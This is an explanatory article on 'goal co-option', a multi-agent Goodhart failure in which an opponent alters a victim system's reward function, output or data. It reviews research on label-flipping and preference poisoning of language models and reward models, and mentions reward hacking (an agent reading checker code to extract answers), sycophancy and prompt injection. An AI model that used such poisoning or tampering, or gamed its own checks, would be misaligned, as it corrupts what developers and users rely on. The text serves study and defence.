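# Goal co-option: when one agent takes over what another system optimizes for

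## What is goal co-option, and where did the idea come from?

Goal co-option is a failure that can occur when several agents act in the same environment. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of an aim, such as a person, a company or a piece of software. In goal co-option, an opponent controls the system that a victim runs on or relies on, and uses this control to change what the victim does. The policy researcher David Manheim published this definition in a 2019 journal article about what goes wrong when agents optimize around one another. The article describes five such failures and covers goal co-option last, in about half a page.

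A shop owner might let a program set prices and score it on each day's profit. If a rival breaks into the shop's server and changes the score to the number of items sold, the program will be as good as ever at raising its score, but it will now cut prices until the shop loses money on every order. The rival doesn't have to outcompete the program or mislead it about demand.

Manheim's account depends on the difference between a goal and a metric. The goal, G, is what the agent, or the person it serves, actually wants. The metric, M, is the measurable stand-in that the agent optimizes; many authors call it a proxy. A reward function, which designers usually build from a metric, is the rule that scores outcomes for a learning or planning system and so determines what the system optimizes for. In the shop, the owner's goal is a business that lasts, the metric is daily profit, and the reward function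 is the few lines of code that turn a day's sales into a score. The rival rewrote that code, but the owner's goal stayed the same.

### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

A metric can fail even when no other agent takes it over. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once officials try to use it for control. *Goodhart's Law*, a reference page on the reasoning and AI forum LessWrong, includes a story about a Soviet factory that was judged by the number of shoes it made, so its managers made more and more tiny shoes.

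*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines the idea more exactly, using a system with many possible states s. A "regulator" wants states that score high on a goal G but cannot observe G, so it sets a threshold c on a metric M and admits only states where M(s) ≥ c. Raising c means optimizing harder. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimization breaks the statistical link between the goal and the metric.

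Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in December 2017 that at least four mechanisms can break the link between a measure and the goal it stands for. MIRI's *New paper*, a short announcement of his work with Manheim, illustrates all four with height as a stand-in for basketball ability.

The regressional kind arises because selecting for a high metric also selects for the error in it. For example, a random seven-footer would probably be worse at basketball than the best player, who is 6 feet 3 inches tall. In the simplest model, the metric M equals the goal G plus noise. If G and the noise follow independent bell curves of equal width centered on zero, a candidate's expected G is half its M. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable because no metric is exact.

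Extremal effects appear when selection pushes a system into a region where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Height usually helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play.

In the causal kind, someone changes the metric without affecting the goal, or changes the goal's by-products in the hope of changing the goal. A person who takes up basketball to get taller makes this mistake.

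The adversarial kind requires a second agent, one with different goals, whose behavior breaks the link. Aspiring professionals might simply lie about their height.

### From one adversarial category to five failures

Goal co-option grew out of dissatisfaction with that last category. Manheim and Garrabrant first divided it by whether the regulator gives the other agent an incentive. When there is no incentive, they call it adversarial misalignment. In this case, the agent knows which metric the regulator will select on and applies its own pressure to make that selection go wrong. Their example is Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, who had warned that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more others corrupt it. In their version, the agent chooses its own metric after seeing the regulator's, and the regulator's later choices then serve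 the agent.

When the regulator gives the agent an incentive, the failure is called a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. In a "normal" cobra effect like this one, the agent changes the metric through a cause the regulator had ignored. In a "non-causal" cobra effect, the agent leaves the causes alone and selects hard on the rewarded metric, which makes regressional or extremal errors worse. For example, a school that earns money for high test scores might enroll only applicants who scored well last year, including some who did so only because they had a good day.

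Manheim and Garrabrant added that there were "clearly further dynamics worth exploring" in conflicts over metrics where nobody offers an incentive. Their own cases conspicuously omit a hostile agent that interferes with the regulator's own machinery. The agent acts only on the world or on the numbers that the regulator will see.

Manheim returned to the subject alone. In *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, which LessWrong lists under 22 September 2018, he called the earlier treatment incomplete and too attached to the picture of one regulator facing one agent. He put five failures in its place. In the wording of his later article, which names an opponent and a victim wherever one agent exploits another, they come to this:

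1. Accidental steering: several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them does not anticipate, and so bring on one of the failures that a single agent can suffer. Fishing fleets in different regions each watch their own catch, and together they pass the point at which the fish population collapses.
2. Coordination failure: agents clash although their goals are potentially compatible. Scientists who compete for a fixed pool of research grants spend effort on the contest that could have gone into the research, sometimes enough to cause a net loss.
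3. Adversarial misalignment, which the 2019 article also calls adversarial optimization: an opponent exploits the victim's incomplete model of how the opponent can influence the system. A chess engine can choose the openings that its opponent plays worst.
4. Input spoofing and filtering: an opponent plants false evidence where the victim will learn from it, or hides true evidence. People can attack a rating system by posting false reviews, or by discouraging the most and least satisfied customers from writing any.
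5. Goal co-option: an opponent has control of the system on which the victim runs, or of another that the victim depends on, and so can change what the victim does.

Accidental steering and coordination failure can affect agents that are trying to cooperate. Manheim noted in another forum post, *Multi-agent overoptimization and embedded agent world models*, that the other three arise only between adversaries.

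In September 2018 he wrote that he meant the list to be exhaustive and free of overlaps, "but I'm not sure either is true." By 2019 he was calling it "conceptually complete," though with several limits. Most of the examples involve two parties, so failures that need three or more may be missing. The list omits systems that corrupt their own evidence, such as a crime-prediction program that sends more police to a district and then learns from the extra crimes they record. It also leaves out flaws that don't come directly from optimizing a metric, such as unnoticed bias in training data.

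### Why Manheim expects such failures

Manheim defines the general category, multi-agent failure, as a case in which an agent that can do well in some situations behaves in ways that damage its own results because of what one or more other agents do. Each agent optimizes its own metric, without explicit coordination or advance knowledge of the others. The agents can be very simple. Manheim cites a case that the biologist Michael Eisen described in 2011, in which two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an ordinary book about flies cost $23,698,655.93.

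He expects more of this because every agent's model of the others is simplified. He starts from a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Manheim draws the converse lesson that control will be imperfect where the system is more complex than the model. Other agents are especially hard to model, and machine-learning systems often treat other agents' behavior as random noise or implicitly assume that none of them is hostile. The more a system's behavior depends on agents that adapt, the further it can move from the conditions under which anyone learned to predict it.

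His main example is poker. A player has to estimate both the cards and how opponents will bet, which depends on what they infer from the player's own bets. Each added player multiplies the possibilities, until no one can represent them except by rules of thumb.

Game theory offers an established way to analyze such situations, but Manheim thinks its usual models leave out the difficulty by assuming that every agent knows the others' objectives and can reason perfectly from that knowledge. A commenter on his post was not persuaded that incomplete models were to blame, because overfishing would still happen if every fleet knew exactly what the result would be, since each gains from its own catch. That is right about many real fisheries, so a better model would not prevent every failure on the list. The objection is weaker against the formal case Manheim had in mind, where the agents share an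 aim but cross a catastrophic threshold together because they cannot see one another's variables.

### How the definition changed

Goal co-option originally covered cases where an agent directly modifies the victim's reward function or manipulates variables that the victim's model of the system leaves out, rather than control of the victim's system. Manheim gave an example of each case in the September 2018 post. Attackers could target the system an agent runs on and modify its goals, or they could find "exploitable quirks in the goal function" and use them to make the agent optimize for something new, as in the Campbell's law case.

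The break-in replaced the rule in the shop's pricing program, whereas a rival using the other attack exploits the rule the owner chose, without touching the server. Suppose the program always undercuts the cheapest competitor by five percent. A rival who notices this can list a single item at a giveaway price, and the program will drop its own price to five percent below that.

Manheim evidently came to see the difference as important. In the first preprint of his paper, dated 16 October 2018, he kept the old definition of goal co-option but moved the exploitable quirks to adversarial misalignment, where they have stayed. He later moved a remark about risk too, and revised it. In the September post, he had written under goal co-option that exploitable reward functions become more likely as both the agent and the system it manipulates grow more complex. In the 2019 article, he put the remark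 under adversarial optimization and reversed the part about the agent. He now wrote that the danger grows with the complexity of the system and the simplicity of the agent, since agents with better models of their opponents will manipulate simple ones.

The second preprint, dated 31 October 2018, introduced the current definition of goal co-option, which requires that the opponent "controls the system the Victim runs on, or relies on." Manheim kept this wording in the 2019 article.

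The revision narrowed the concept by excluding cases where an opponent manipulates a variable the victim has overlooked, unless the opponent also controls something the victim depends on. This removed an overlap with adversarial misalignment, which already covered victims with incomplete models. But the revision also made the concept much wider, because the opponent no longer has to alter the reward function. Any change that affects the victim's actions now counts, so Manheim's three models include tampering with the victim's output and data as well as its reward. The name therefore fits only some of the cases it covers. If a rival intercepts the shop program's prices on their way to the website and replaces them, that is goal co-option, even though the program is still pursuing the profit it was built to pursue.

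The phrase "relies on" widens the concept again. An opponent can qualify without entering the machine the victim runs on if, for example, it controls a store of data the victim learns from.

Manheim took longer to settle on his labels than on his definition. In the preprint's abstract, he called the fifth failure "goal co-option or direct hacking," as if they were the same. In his forum post about the preprint, he listed them separately, with direct hacking as a last category that leads into harder problems about embedded agents. Embedded agents are part of the world they act on, so others can interfere with their workings as well as with the information that reaches them. The two categories are hard to separate under the definition he published in 2019, because an agent that hacks the software another agent runs on gains the control that goal co-option requires.

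## How can an opponent take over another system's optimization?

An optimizing system takes in data, scores its options with a reward function and outputs a decision. An opponent who controls the system's machinery can interfere at each of these points. In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Manheim models these attacks as external reward function modification (model 5.1), output interception (5.2) and data or label interception (5.3). Each model is one sentence long and has no equations. Manheim comments briefly on how visible such attacks are and how sophisticated agents fare, but he doesn't work out for each model what the victim would notice or whether a more capable victim would be safer.

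An invented example can help answer both questions. A company uses a software agent to buy parts from one of three suppliers. A database lists their quality scores as 9 for A, 6 for B and 3 for C. The agent's reward for choosing a supplier equals that supplier's score, so it orders from A. The opponent owns C. The table shows each step of a single order.

| Where the opponent interferes | Stored scores (A, B, C) | Rewards the agent computes (A, B, C) | Agent's choice | Order goes to |
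|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 9, 6, 3 | 9, 6, 3 | A | A |
| Reward function (5.1) | 9, 6, 3 | 9, 6, 13 | C | C |
| Output (5.2) | 9, 6, 3 | 9, 6, 3 | A | C |
| Data (5.3) | 9, 6, 10 | 9, 6, 10 | C | C |

### Changing the reward function

In model 5.1, the opponent must be able to change the code or settings that score the agent's options. The opponent adds a ten-point bonus for supplier C, which brings C's reward to 13. The agent still reads the true scores, does the arithmetic correctly and picks the highest reward. If the company logs only rewards and choices, the purchase will look sensible in its records. A log that also includes the stored scores would expose the change, because a supplier with a score of 3 can't earn a reward of 13 under the rule the company approved.

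An accident in early work on language models shows how well an optimizer can perform for the wrong objective. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug at OpenAI that flipped the sign of the reward, so that training rewarded the model most for the text people rated worst. Flipping the reward alone would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed a penalty that keeps the writing close to natural language, and the combination left the text fluent. The human raters had correctly followed instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only when training had finished.

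That failure was obvious to anyone who read the output. Manheim is more concerned with slight changes to a reward function, whose effects may not be apparent until after deployment. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case with no opponent. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and among other changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its automated tests generally looked good, as did a small user trial. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. Within days it was clear that the model was flattering people and endorsing their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew the update.

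Because several changes went in at once, the episode doesn't isolate the new signal's effect. But it supports Manheim's point about delay. OpenAI missed the effect even though it knew what it had changed, and if an opponent edits a company's reward function, the company doesn't know there is a change to test.

### Intercepting the output

In model 5.2, the opponent controls the channel between the agent and whatever carries out its decisions, such as the company's ordering system. The opponent doesn't have to alter the agent or understand how it works. The agent chooses A, and the opponent rewrites the order so that it goes to C.

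The agent's own records are accurate and show a decision to buy from A, so an auditor who examined only the agent would find nothing wrong. The evidence is in the order that C received or the invoice that C sent.

As with the shop's intercepted prices, the name "co-option" fits poorly here, because the opponent discards the agent's choice and could have achieved the same result by forging an order from a company that had no agent. The name fits better if the opponent changes only part of the output. For example, if the agent also works out which parts the company needs and gets the spending approved, an opponent who replaces only the supplier's name benefits from that work.

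Interception can also damage later decisions. If nobody notices the substitution and the agent updates its scores from the quality of the parts it receives, C's bad parts will lower A's score. Once that score falls below 6, the agent will switch to B, although A has done nothing wrong.

### Changing the data or labels

Manheim's third model covers an opponent who modifies "externally stored scoring rules (labels) or data inputs." The published sentence describes these as provided to the victim's output, presumably a mistake for inputs provided to the victim. In the purchasing example, the opponent changes C's score from 3 to 10, which requires control of a database that might belong to another company. This differs from input spoofing, such as posting fake reviews to raise the score, because the opponent edits the record directly.

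The agent applies the approved rule correctly and orders from C. Its log, the reward code, the stored scores and the order are all consistent. The company could find the fraud only by comparing C's score with an older copy of the database or with the parts C delivers.

Restoring the 3 would correct the agent's behavior, because the agent looks up the scores each time. But when a system learns from altered data, the error remains in the trained system even after someone corrects the data. Manheim's only example of goal co-option is a 2012 attack on training. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, by Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, describes this attack on a type of program that learns to sort items into two classes by finding the boundary that separates labeled examples by the widest margin. The attacker can flip a limited number of training labels, for example from "malicious"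 to "benign," and tries to make the trained program make as many mistakes as possible.

Choosing which labels to flip is difficult because every flip can move the boundary. Finding the best 20 out of 300 would require checking more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations. The researchers abandoned an exhaustive search after a month and devised an approximation that took about three seconds.

The researchers first tested the method on artificial data, with 100 items for training and 800 for testing. Using it to flip 20 training labels raised the error rate of a classifier with a curved boundary from 3.2 to 32.4 percent on one pattern and from 5.1 to 40.8 percent on another. Flipping 20 labels at random raised it only to 4.0 and 9.4 percent. They then trained on 200 items from each of ten real data sets and measured how many flips would push the error rate to 50 percent, no better than guessing. Depending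 on the data set, this took between 2.2 and 22.3 percent of the labels with curved boundaries and between 17.3 and 44.2 percent with straight ones.

The experiments show that well-chosen flips do far more harm than random mistakes, but they illustrate goal co-option poorly. This attacker wants only errors, and a classifier reduced to guessing isn't optimizing for the attacker's goal or anyone else's. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) separates attacks on availability, which stop people from using a system, from attacks on integrity, which make its predictions "align with the adversary's objective." The 2012 attack is an attack on availability. NIST says these attacks usually show up in standard measures of accuracy, so a victim that tested its classifier would probably notice.

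Recent attacks on language models come closer to a takeover. Developers commonly train these models on comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, considered a dishonest annotator who can reverse the choices but can't edit the answers. In their experiments the attacker wanted longer answers, a harmless aim, and used the victim's own training process to get them. An existing attack that reversed 5 percent of the choices made answers between 25 and 163 percent longer on average, depending on the model and the data. Kusaka and colleagues could still lengthen the answers with 8 to 30 percent fewer reversals.

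Reversing preference labels gives an opponent cruder control than rewriting a reward function. As *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) explains, the attacker can't add comparisons, and the effect of any one reversal on the trained model is hard to predict. In a simplified class of models, though, each reversal shifts a training step by a fixed amount that the attacker can calculate beforehand. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) use the same fact for defense by removing or giving less weight to the comparisons whose reversal would matter most, though this loses some information from comparisons that weren't tampered with.

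Altered labels can also change a reward function. Many developers use human comparisons to train a separate reward model, whose scores then guide the training of language models. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) further trained existing reward models on 1,000 comparisons of medical or financial advice, always labeling the harmful answer as better. Before this training, one of these models scored the harmful answer higher in none of 799 test pairs covering eight areas of advice. It scored the harmful answer higher in 88 percent of the pairs after the medical training and in more than 95 percent after the financial training.

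On a standard test for reward models, the altered model scored only about five points lower overall than before and still beat another, unaltered model. Its scores on the safety questions fell by 6.6 points after the financial training and 11 after the medical training, but a developer who looked only at the overall result could easily have missed the change.

Every label in that further training favored harm, so the experiment doesn't show what flipping a few labels would do. It does show how models 5.1 and 5.3 can merge. A company that writes its reward function by hand, as in the purchasing example, keeps the rule separate from the data. If it instead learns the reward function from labels, an opponent who controls the labels can change the rule without editing the code.

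### Does it help if the victim is more capable?

Manheim thinks many of the five failures he describes are more of a problem for more sophisticated agents. In the purchasing example, the effect of making the agent more capable depends on where the opponent interferes.

Once an opponent has modified the victim's reward function, making the victim more capable helps the opponent. Suppose a later version of the purchasing agent can also negotiate contracts and write the specifications for parts. It will negotiate with C and write specifications that C can meet, because doing so earns the bonus. If the agent follows only its reward, it has no reason to report the bonus, even if it detects it.

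When the opponent intercepts the agent's output, choosing a better supplier makes no difference, because the order goes to C regardless. The agent's ability helps only if the agent can see invoices or deliveries and work out that they don't match its decisions.

An agent can resist falsified data more easily than a modified reward function. If the agent begins to add a delivery score to the quality score, and A has 8 for delivery while C has 5, A wins by 17 to 15 even with C's quality score falsified to 10. Under the modified reward function, C still wins because its true scores plus the bonus come to 18. A smaller bonus would have failed, but an opponent who writes the reward function can make the bonus as large as necessary, while one who falsifies data has to counter every source of evidence the agent learns to consult.

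This advantage depends on the agent checking its data when it makes a decision. An agent that learns from altered data may learn the wrong lesson faster. In the 2012 experiments, the machines with curved boundaries, which were more flexible, were generally easier to ruin. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) trained 24 language models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on data sets in which up to 2 percent of the examples were harmful. Larger models generally picked up the harmful behavior faster, though one family, Gemma 2, probably showed the opposite trend. They added harmful examples rather than flipping labels, and their models are now old, so the result is only suggestive for label attacks today.

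Kusaka and colleagues proved that when training leaves a reward model's internal representation of text fixed, using a richer representation never reduces the number of reversals an attacker needs to reach the same target. This guarantee does not hold when training also changes the representation, as it did in their experiments with language models.

### Access to the victim's machinery

All three models require access, and Manheim calls insecure computers a "very tempting weak point" that may take much less effort to exploit than fooling the system. He presents this as a possibility and offers no measurements. To get C chosen by deception, its owner would have to learn how the company judges quality and then produce convincing false evidence, while someone who can edit the database has to change only one number. Deception would be easier if the agent were gullible and its server well guarded.

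An opponent may not have to break into the system. NIST points out that attackers can modify the third-party code, much of it open source, that machine-learning programs depend on. Puri and Prakash warn that developers routinely download reward models from public collections and use them as they are.

Manheim adds that altering inputs during training may leave less obvious traces than making up data. Fake reviews come from accounts that someone can investigate, and they may share suspicious dates or wording. But an edited score looks like any other score unless the database keeps a history of changes that the opponent can't erase.

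An opponent who can read the system but not change it can still benefit. Manheim says that this "pure observation" isn't itself an attack, but it can prepare the way for other exploits. C's owner might learn that A leads with 9 points and that price doesn't count, and then arrange just enough false praise to bring C to 10. That would be input spoofing, and knowing the exact target would make it easier. NIST also notes that access to a system's data, code or parameters can be crucial for stronger attacks, even when the attacker can't modify them. Reading the files wouldn't change the company's scores, rewards or orders, so the company could discover it only from a log of who had opened them.

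## Is goal co-option a distinct failure, and is it a Goodhart effect?

In goal co-option, adversarial misalignment and input spoofing, the victim ends up doing what suits the opponent. Goal co-option deserves its own category only if control of the victim's machinery makes a real difference. The hardest comparison is with "optimization theft" (model 3.2 in Manheim's 2019 paper), which Manheim classifies as adversarial misalignment. There, the opponent exploits the victim's optimization without altering the victim.

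### Stealing optimization from an unaltered victim

In model 3.2, the victim V uses the metric M_V = G_V + X, where X is something that raises V's metric without serving V's goal, G_V. The opponent O sees this and chooses the metric M_O = G_O × X. The formulas come from the Campbell's law model of Manheim and Garrabrant, who called the two parties the regulator and the agent.

Suppose a company scores a supplier's offers. G_V is an offer's real value to the company, and X is the polish of its presentation. The company's score is the sum of the two, because its staff can't tell them apart. G_O is the supplier's profit. Let G_V, X and G_O be independent and follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a negative profit just means a below-average one.

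The supplier's metric, profit times polish, looks useless at first because its correlation with profit across all offers is zero. It is high for profitable offers with a polished presentation, but equally high for unprofitable offers with a shabby one, since both factors are then negative and their product is positive.

Suppose the company now keeps only offers that score at least 2, about 7.9 percent of them. Polish helps an offer pass, so the average X rises from 0 to about 1.32, and only about 4 percent of the offers that pass have below-average polish. For the rest, profit times polish has the same sign as profit. The correlation between G_O and M_O equals the average of X divided by the square root of the average of X², so it rises from 0 before selection to 1.32/√2.32, or about 0.87, afterwards.

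The company's selection alone doesn't raise the supplier's profit, because profit doesn't affect the score. The supplier gains by choosing which offers to send before the company selects among them. The table shows the result when the supplier sends only offers for which M_O is at least 1.

| Who selects | Average value to the company (G_V) | Average profit for the supplier (G_O) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
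| Only the supplier | 0 | 0 |
| Only the company | 1.32 | 0 |
| The supplier, then the company | 1.01 | 1.25 |

The supplier earns nothing from its choice until the company rejects the shabby, unprofitable offers, which is why Manheim calls O's metric "purely parasitic." The company gets worse offers than it would have picked from an unfiltered set, although nobody has changed its scoring rule, data or decisions.

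The paper says that G_O and M_O are uncorrelated over the full set of states when X follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². This is true only if μ is zero, a condition the paper doesn't state. With G_O centered on zero, the correlation is μ/√(μ² + σ²), so if μ equals σ, O's metric already has a correlation of 0.71 with its goal before V acts.

Manheim's real example of such manipulation is the energy company Enron. Some electricity grids use an optimization program with known criteria to set prices and tell producers what to do. An owner of power plants or lines can schedule maintenance so that the program sets prices in the owner's favor. Some of what Enron did in California's market was illegal, although Manheim, citing a 2002 *Los Angeles Times* report on the manipulation, describes it as legal. Timothy Belden, who ran Enron's West Coast trading, pleaded guilty in October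 2002 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and admitted that the company had sent the market's operators false information. In Manheim's terms, sending false information is spoofing, and timing real maintenance to influence prices is adversarial misalignment.

The electricity case also shows that the definition of goal co-option is too broad if read literally. A grid operator relies on power plants, so anyone who controls a plant controls a system "the Victim runs on, or relies on," and the maintenance trick counts as co-option. Manheim's three models suggest a narrower reading, in which the opponent changes the victim's reward function, data or output. One way to apply this reading is to imagine that an engineer restores the victim's code, records and connections to the state its owner approved, and retrains the victim if it has learned from altered data. That would end a case of co-option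 until the opponent got in again, but it would not affect the maintenance schedule or the supplier's choice of offers.

### Planted evidence and altered records

An anonymous journal reviewer questioned how goal co-option differs from input spoofing, writing that part of model 5.3, in which the opponent alters data or labels, "seems the same as model 4.1," in which the opponent plants false evidence. Manheim replied that the fifth failure concerns changes "at the point where the system trains on the data," which may take fewer resources and be less noticeable than planting false data in the world beforehand.

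That reply doesn't establish a difference in kind. The effort required varies by case, and posting a fake review takes much less than breaking into a well-guarded database. The point about training doesn't distinguish the two models either. In Manheim's definition of spoofing, the opponent puts false evidence "into the training data stream," and model 5.3 also covers data that a system only looks up.

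Distinguishing events from records works better. In model 4.1, someone posted a fake review and the victim's record of it is accurate, whereas in model 5.3 the record no longer matches what arrived. Restoring a backup made on the day of collection would correct the altered record in model 5.3, but in model 4.1 the backup would still contain the fake review.

The same reviewer thought one of Manheim's spoofing examples, in which traders post orders and quickly cancel them, belonged under model 3.1, a case of adversarial misalignment in which the opponent steers the victim toward states where its metric is especially noisy. In his reply, Manheim distinguished the two more precisely. He described a trader who offers to buy a million shares at $10 while they sell elsewhere for $5, then cancels at once. A program that buys shares to fill the order loses money, perhaps to the trader who posted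 it. The program would have lost nothing if the order had been genuine, so it hasn't misread a real order. Adversarial misalignment covers real trades that other programs misinterpret. He conceded that the difference was small.

Some attacks remain hard to classify. The dishonest annotator in the 2025 label-flipping experiments enters false preferences through the channel the developer provides, so there is no true label to restore. That is closer to spoofing, even though the training data end up the same as if an intruder had edited the file. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, an informal summary of research in progress, raises a similar difficulty. It concerns artificial assistants that have to learn their reward functions while humans act alongside them. One agent may have an incentive to manipulate another's reward function to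 change how the other behaves. If it does so by influencing the feedback, it gets the result of model 5.1 without access to anyone's code.

### Is it a special case of something else?

Rohin Shah, who raised the point about overfishing and wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, also made a more general objection. In November 2018, he suggested that spoofing and goal co-option both seemed to be special cases of adversarial misalignment, which he considered a special case of the principal-agent problem. Economists use that term for the difficulty of getting someone to act on another's behalf when their interests differ.

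Manheim didn't defend his categories at the time. He agreed that much related work existed, in fields from public policy to law, and said sorting out the connections might take another paper. He answered more directly in a later forum comment, writing that many multi-agent failures are principal-agent problems, but some are tragedies of the commons and others are "more direct corruption of the other agents."

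A recent attempt to apply the economic theory to AI supports him on this. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a principal that hands out tasks to agents whose goals may conflict with its own and who know or do things it can't observe. The standard remedy is to change what the agents gain from their choices. For example, an employer who can't watch a gold miner work can pay a bonus when the miner finds gold.

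An intruder hasn't agreed to do a task and isn't paid for one, so the employer has no bonus to adjust. If the intruder alters the record of how much gold was mined, the miner's bonus stops working too, because the employer now bases it on a false record. Shah's label fits better when the opponent is a hosting company or a labeling contractor, since the victim's owner delegated work to them and can't see everything they do.

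Whether co-option is a kind of adversarial misalignment depends on how much the victim's ignorance matters. Manheim defines adversarial misalignment by the victim's incomplete model of the opponent and attributes all five failures to "models that do not fully account for other agent behavior." This explains optimization theft well, since a company that knew how the supplier chose its offers could ignore polish or demand to see every offer. Likewise, a buyer with a better model could discount fake reviews.

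Understanding the opponent helps less against co-option. Before the owner of supplier C rewrites its reward function, the purchasing agent might know that the owner has the server password and predict every change, but still be unable to lock anyone out. Once the new rule is in place, the agent will follow it even if it understands perfectly what happened. An agent that knows which data are false can disregard them. In other cases, the knowledge helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it, such as an engineer who changes the password in time. A victim can therefore suffer co-option even with a complete model of its opponent, so co-option isn't strictly a special case of adversarial misalignment.

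Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, give an explanation that resembles Manheim's and does not cover co-option. They argue that developers train AI systems as if the world will stay the same after deployment, but people, institutions and other programs adapt. Students may change how they study once they have an AI tutor, regulators revise their rules for algorithmic trading, and pricing programs that learn against one another can end up charging higher prices without agreeing to collude. In each case, others respond to what a system does and don't need access to its internal workings.

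This kind of access also distinguishes "direct hacking," which Manheim sometimes equates with goal co-option and sometimes lists separately. Hacking bypasses the victim's ordinary channels, which optimization theft and spoofing use. In a follow-up post, Manheim says hacking can't easily happen when an agent deals with its surroundings only through a defined channel. He adds that exploits still get through defined channels when designers let those channels carry what amounts to program code. Prompt injection, in which an AI agent reads text as data but obeys it as an instruction, is a borderline case for the same reason.

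### Does an overwritten reward meet the definition?

Even if goal co-option is a distinct failure, it might still be a Goodhart effect, and causal Goodhart looks like the closest match. In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, Krakovna and Kumar (2019) place tampering in that category. Normally, the true objective influences its proxy. An agent tampers when it acts on another variable that also influences the proxy, so that the proxy rises without any gain in the true objective. In their example, an agent that is supposed to deliver diamonds changes its reward function to reward rocks.

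Their list of candidates for W closely matches Manheim's models, except that it has no counterpart to output interception. It includes the parameters of the reward function, which O changes in model 5.1, and human feedback and the agent's observations, which O can change in model 5.3. The motives also differ, because an agent tampers to raise its own score, whereas O rewrites V's score to change V's behavior and has no stake in whether the score goes up.

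Manheim and Garrabrant classify interference by who does it. A teacher who changes students' grades makes the grades useless as a measure of learning. If the teacher is the regulator, this is a causal Goodhart effect, but they note that it is "a different case" if the teacher is another agent. By that rule, co-option would be an adversarial Goodhart effect, if it is one at all. Krakovna and Kumar were unsure where to put adversarial effects in their own scheme. They thought these effects could arise anywhere between the ideal objective and the one that programmers implement, because an adversary can exploit any difference between U* and U. An opponent who controls the reward function can also create a difference where none existed.

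That freedom makes it hard to fit co-option into the 2018 definition, which requires *optimization* to cause the link between goal and metric to collapse. In the purchasing example, the agent's rewards originally match the suppliers' quality scores exactly. The ten-point bonus for C lowers the correlation between the two from 1 to about −0.57 before the agent has chosen anything. The edit would have broken the link even if the agent had then picked suppliers at random.

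Goal co-option still has some connection to Goodhart effects, because the victim's optimization makes the damage worse. Picking at random would give the company an average quality of 6, while maximizing the altered reward gives it C, with a quality of 3. The fact that the opponent was optimizing when it chose the edit is a weaker reason. If that were enough, any deliberate sabotage that spoils a metric would count as a Goodhart effect, including a break-in to smash the instruments, and the term would no longer be useful.

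A subtler edit could fully meet the definition. Suppose the opponent leaves the rewards for ordinary orders unchanged and adds the bonus for C only on orders above 10,000 parts, a size the agent never orders until it has searched hard for bulk discounts. Reward and quality would agree in every routine check and diverge only as the agent optimized, so the opponent would have deliberately created an extremal Goodhart effect.

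Output interception (Manheim's model 5.2) isn't a Goodhart effect, because the agent's metric still tracks its goal. Manheim says his list excludes cases that don't directly involve overoptimizing a metric, so by that standard output interception shouldn't be on it.

The answer for the reward function is different under looser definitions. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking as occurring when optimization shifts a model's outputs toward those that score well on the proxy but do worse on the true objective. This definition doesn't depend on who built the proxy, so a model trained on an opponent's reward function would count as reward hacking.

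### How later authors classify it

Recent work on Goodhart's law mostly leaves out outside opponents. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites the four kinds of Goodhart effect described in 2018 but attributes the gap between proxy and goal to the proxy, not to anyone's intent. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) sorts effects by severity. Optimization stays useful when extreme errors in the metric are rarer than extreme values of the goal, but if those errors are common enough, optimizing harder lowers the goal's value. But someone who writes the reward function can choose how extreme the errors are.

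*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) keeps the adversarial kind but redefines the adversary as the optimizer itself, such as an agent that reads the source code of the program checking its work and extracts the expected answers. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) similarly distinguishes exploitation that emerges from a model's own training from exploitation that someone else provokes with adversarial inputs, and studies only the first.

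*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) contains the closest match to Manheim's border. In its "Goodhart regime," an agent shifts effort toward whatever a fixed evaluation measures. The paper conjectures that a "Campbell regime" could follow, in which a more capable agent weakens the evaluation by producing work that is harder to assess. The definition of the Campbell regime explicitly excludes changing the evaluator's code, so it comes close to model 5.1 but does not include it.

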